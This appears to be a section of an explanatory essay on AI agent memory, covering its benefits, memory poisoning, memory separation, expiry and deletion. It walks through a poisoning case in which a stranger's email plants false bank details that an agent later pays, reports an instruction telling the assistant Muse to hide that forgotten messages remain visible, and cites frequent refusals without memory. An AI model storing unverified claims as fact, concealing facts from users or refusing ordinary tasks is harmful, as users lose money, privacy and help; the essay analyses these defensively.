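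### What memory is good for

The top row of the MemJoin table, which gives the results with no history, supports giving agents memory. Without history, the model disclosed nothing, but it refused all or part of the task in more than half of its answers, and the judges found it only about half as helpful as it was with memory. Memory made less difference to task completion, a stricter measure. The model completed 12.8% of the tasks without history and between 13.5% and 20.1% with the memory systems.

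An agent that remembers also needs fewer instructions. "Sort things out with the landlord" is much clearer if the agent remembers last month's broken boiler and the user's rule against phone calls. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of a training plan that changes as the rest of someone's life does, which would be hard for an agent that remembered nothing from previous days.

Memory can also prevent expensive mistakes, even when the remembered details seem as trivial as those in Meta's example of the plumber. An agent that knows which plumber did the work, what he quoted and which account he used last time is much more likely to spot a fake invoice than one that can judge the invoice only by its appearance.

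### Planted false memories

That protection fails if the remembered account number is false. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store something untrue that affects what it does later. Cross reports that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes memory poisoning in its top ten risks for agents.

Suppose a stranger's email in January persuades an agent that the user's plumber has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account details to memory. When a genuine invoice from the plumber arrives in March, the agent pays the stranger. A prompt injection filter could have caught the email only in January, when nothing harmful happened. In March the agent sees only a real invoice and its own note. Deleting the email in February would not prevent the payment, because the note would still be in memory.

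A summary saved to memory can omit where a claim came from. "An email claimed that the plumber's account has changed" may become "The plumber's account has changed", and the agent then treats a stranger's claim as fact. The research system CaMeL labels each value with its origin. If memories kept these labels, software could require confirmation before the agent sent money based on an unverified email.

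Muse's rule against inventing details wouldn't help here, because a false email is still a kind of evidence. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine, as NebuSec did with Muse, can change the memory without sending an email. CIMemories and MemJoin don't measure the risk of false memories, because all the memories in them are true within their invented worlds, so a system could do well on both and still treat the January email as true.

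### Separate memories and expiry dates

One way to keep the scan out of the message to the manager is to give the agent separate memories for health and work. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues study a mild version in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorting the same memories into groups by subject. If the model still receives every group, the sorting can guide it but can't stop it from using the health memories. A stricter version could use software to withhold those memories whenever the recipient is an employer. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes this kind of audience-based boundary, which doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

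With such a boundary, the work side of the agent would learn only that Thursday morning is busy, which is enough to write the message. The boundary is inconvenient when a task belongs to both sides. If the woman asks for lighter duties on medical grounds, the agent needs some health information and has to ask her for it. One extra question seems better than accidentally telling her manager about her health. Separation helps less within a single subject, as with the letter to the financial aid office, where some financial facts belong and others don't.

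Expiry reduces all three risks, since a deleted fact can't leak, be combined with another or be stolen. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations rose steadily as they added inappropriate facts to its memory, while completeness stayed the same. Deleting such facts should therefore barely reduce completeness, if the agent can tell which they are. The agent could delete the calendar entry on Friday and the receipt once the return period ends. But if both arrive in the same week, it could still combine them. Some facts, such as a penicillin allergy, should never expire.

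Storing less runs into the same difficulty. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that skips sessions not worth remembering. The filter helped agents retain what mattered when it chose perfectly, but choosing accurately remains unsolved. Because the filter was meant to save space, it could also keep a very private session that was worth remembering.

### Inspecting and deleting

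Muse users can see and edit what it remembers, which is a good way to catch a wrong address or a false account number if they look. According to TIME, most users probably don't know the files exist, and an hourly process could change them 720 times in a month. Inspection is also a poor way to catch entries that are revealing only in combination, because the receipt and the calendar entry each look harmless in a list. In this example, the approval prompt would probably protect her better, because Muse shows a message before sending it and she would notice the word "pregnancy" in a two-line email to her manager.

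TIME found that after a user has Muse forget a fact with Meta's "forget" command, the message in which the user shared it can remain in the chat. Muse's instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". Keeping the chat history may be reasonable, since the user can see it and might want it. Instructing Muse not to mention it is much harder to defend, because someone who asks an agent to forget a pregnancy may be about to hand the phone to a relative.

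The folic acid purchase could exist in several places by the time she wants it gone.

| Copy | What removes it |
| --- | --- |
| The receipt in her mailbox | Deleting the email there |
| Anything she told the agent about it | Deleting the chat |
| The fact in the agent's memory | "Forget", or editing the memory |
| The agent's guess that she is pregnant | "Forget", if the agent connects the guess with the request |
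| An email that has already reached her manager | Nothing she can do |

She should first delete the receipt email or disconnect the mailbox, then tell the agent to forget, and then check the files herself after the next hourly update. If she clears the memory while the receipt is still in a connected mailbox, a later update could read the receipt and store the fact again. Resetting Muse is more thorough because it deletes all her Muse data, but she also loses the plumber's account number and everything else she wanted it to remember.
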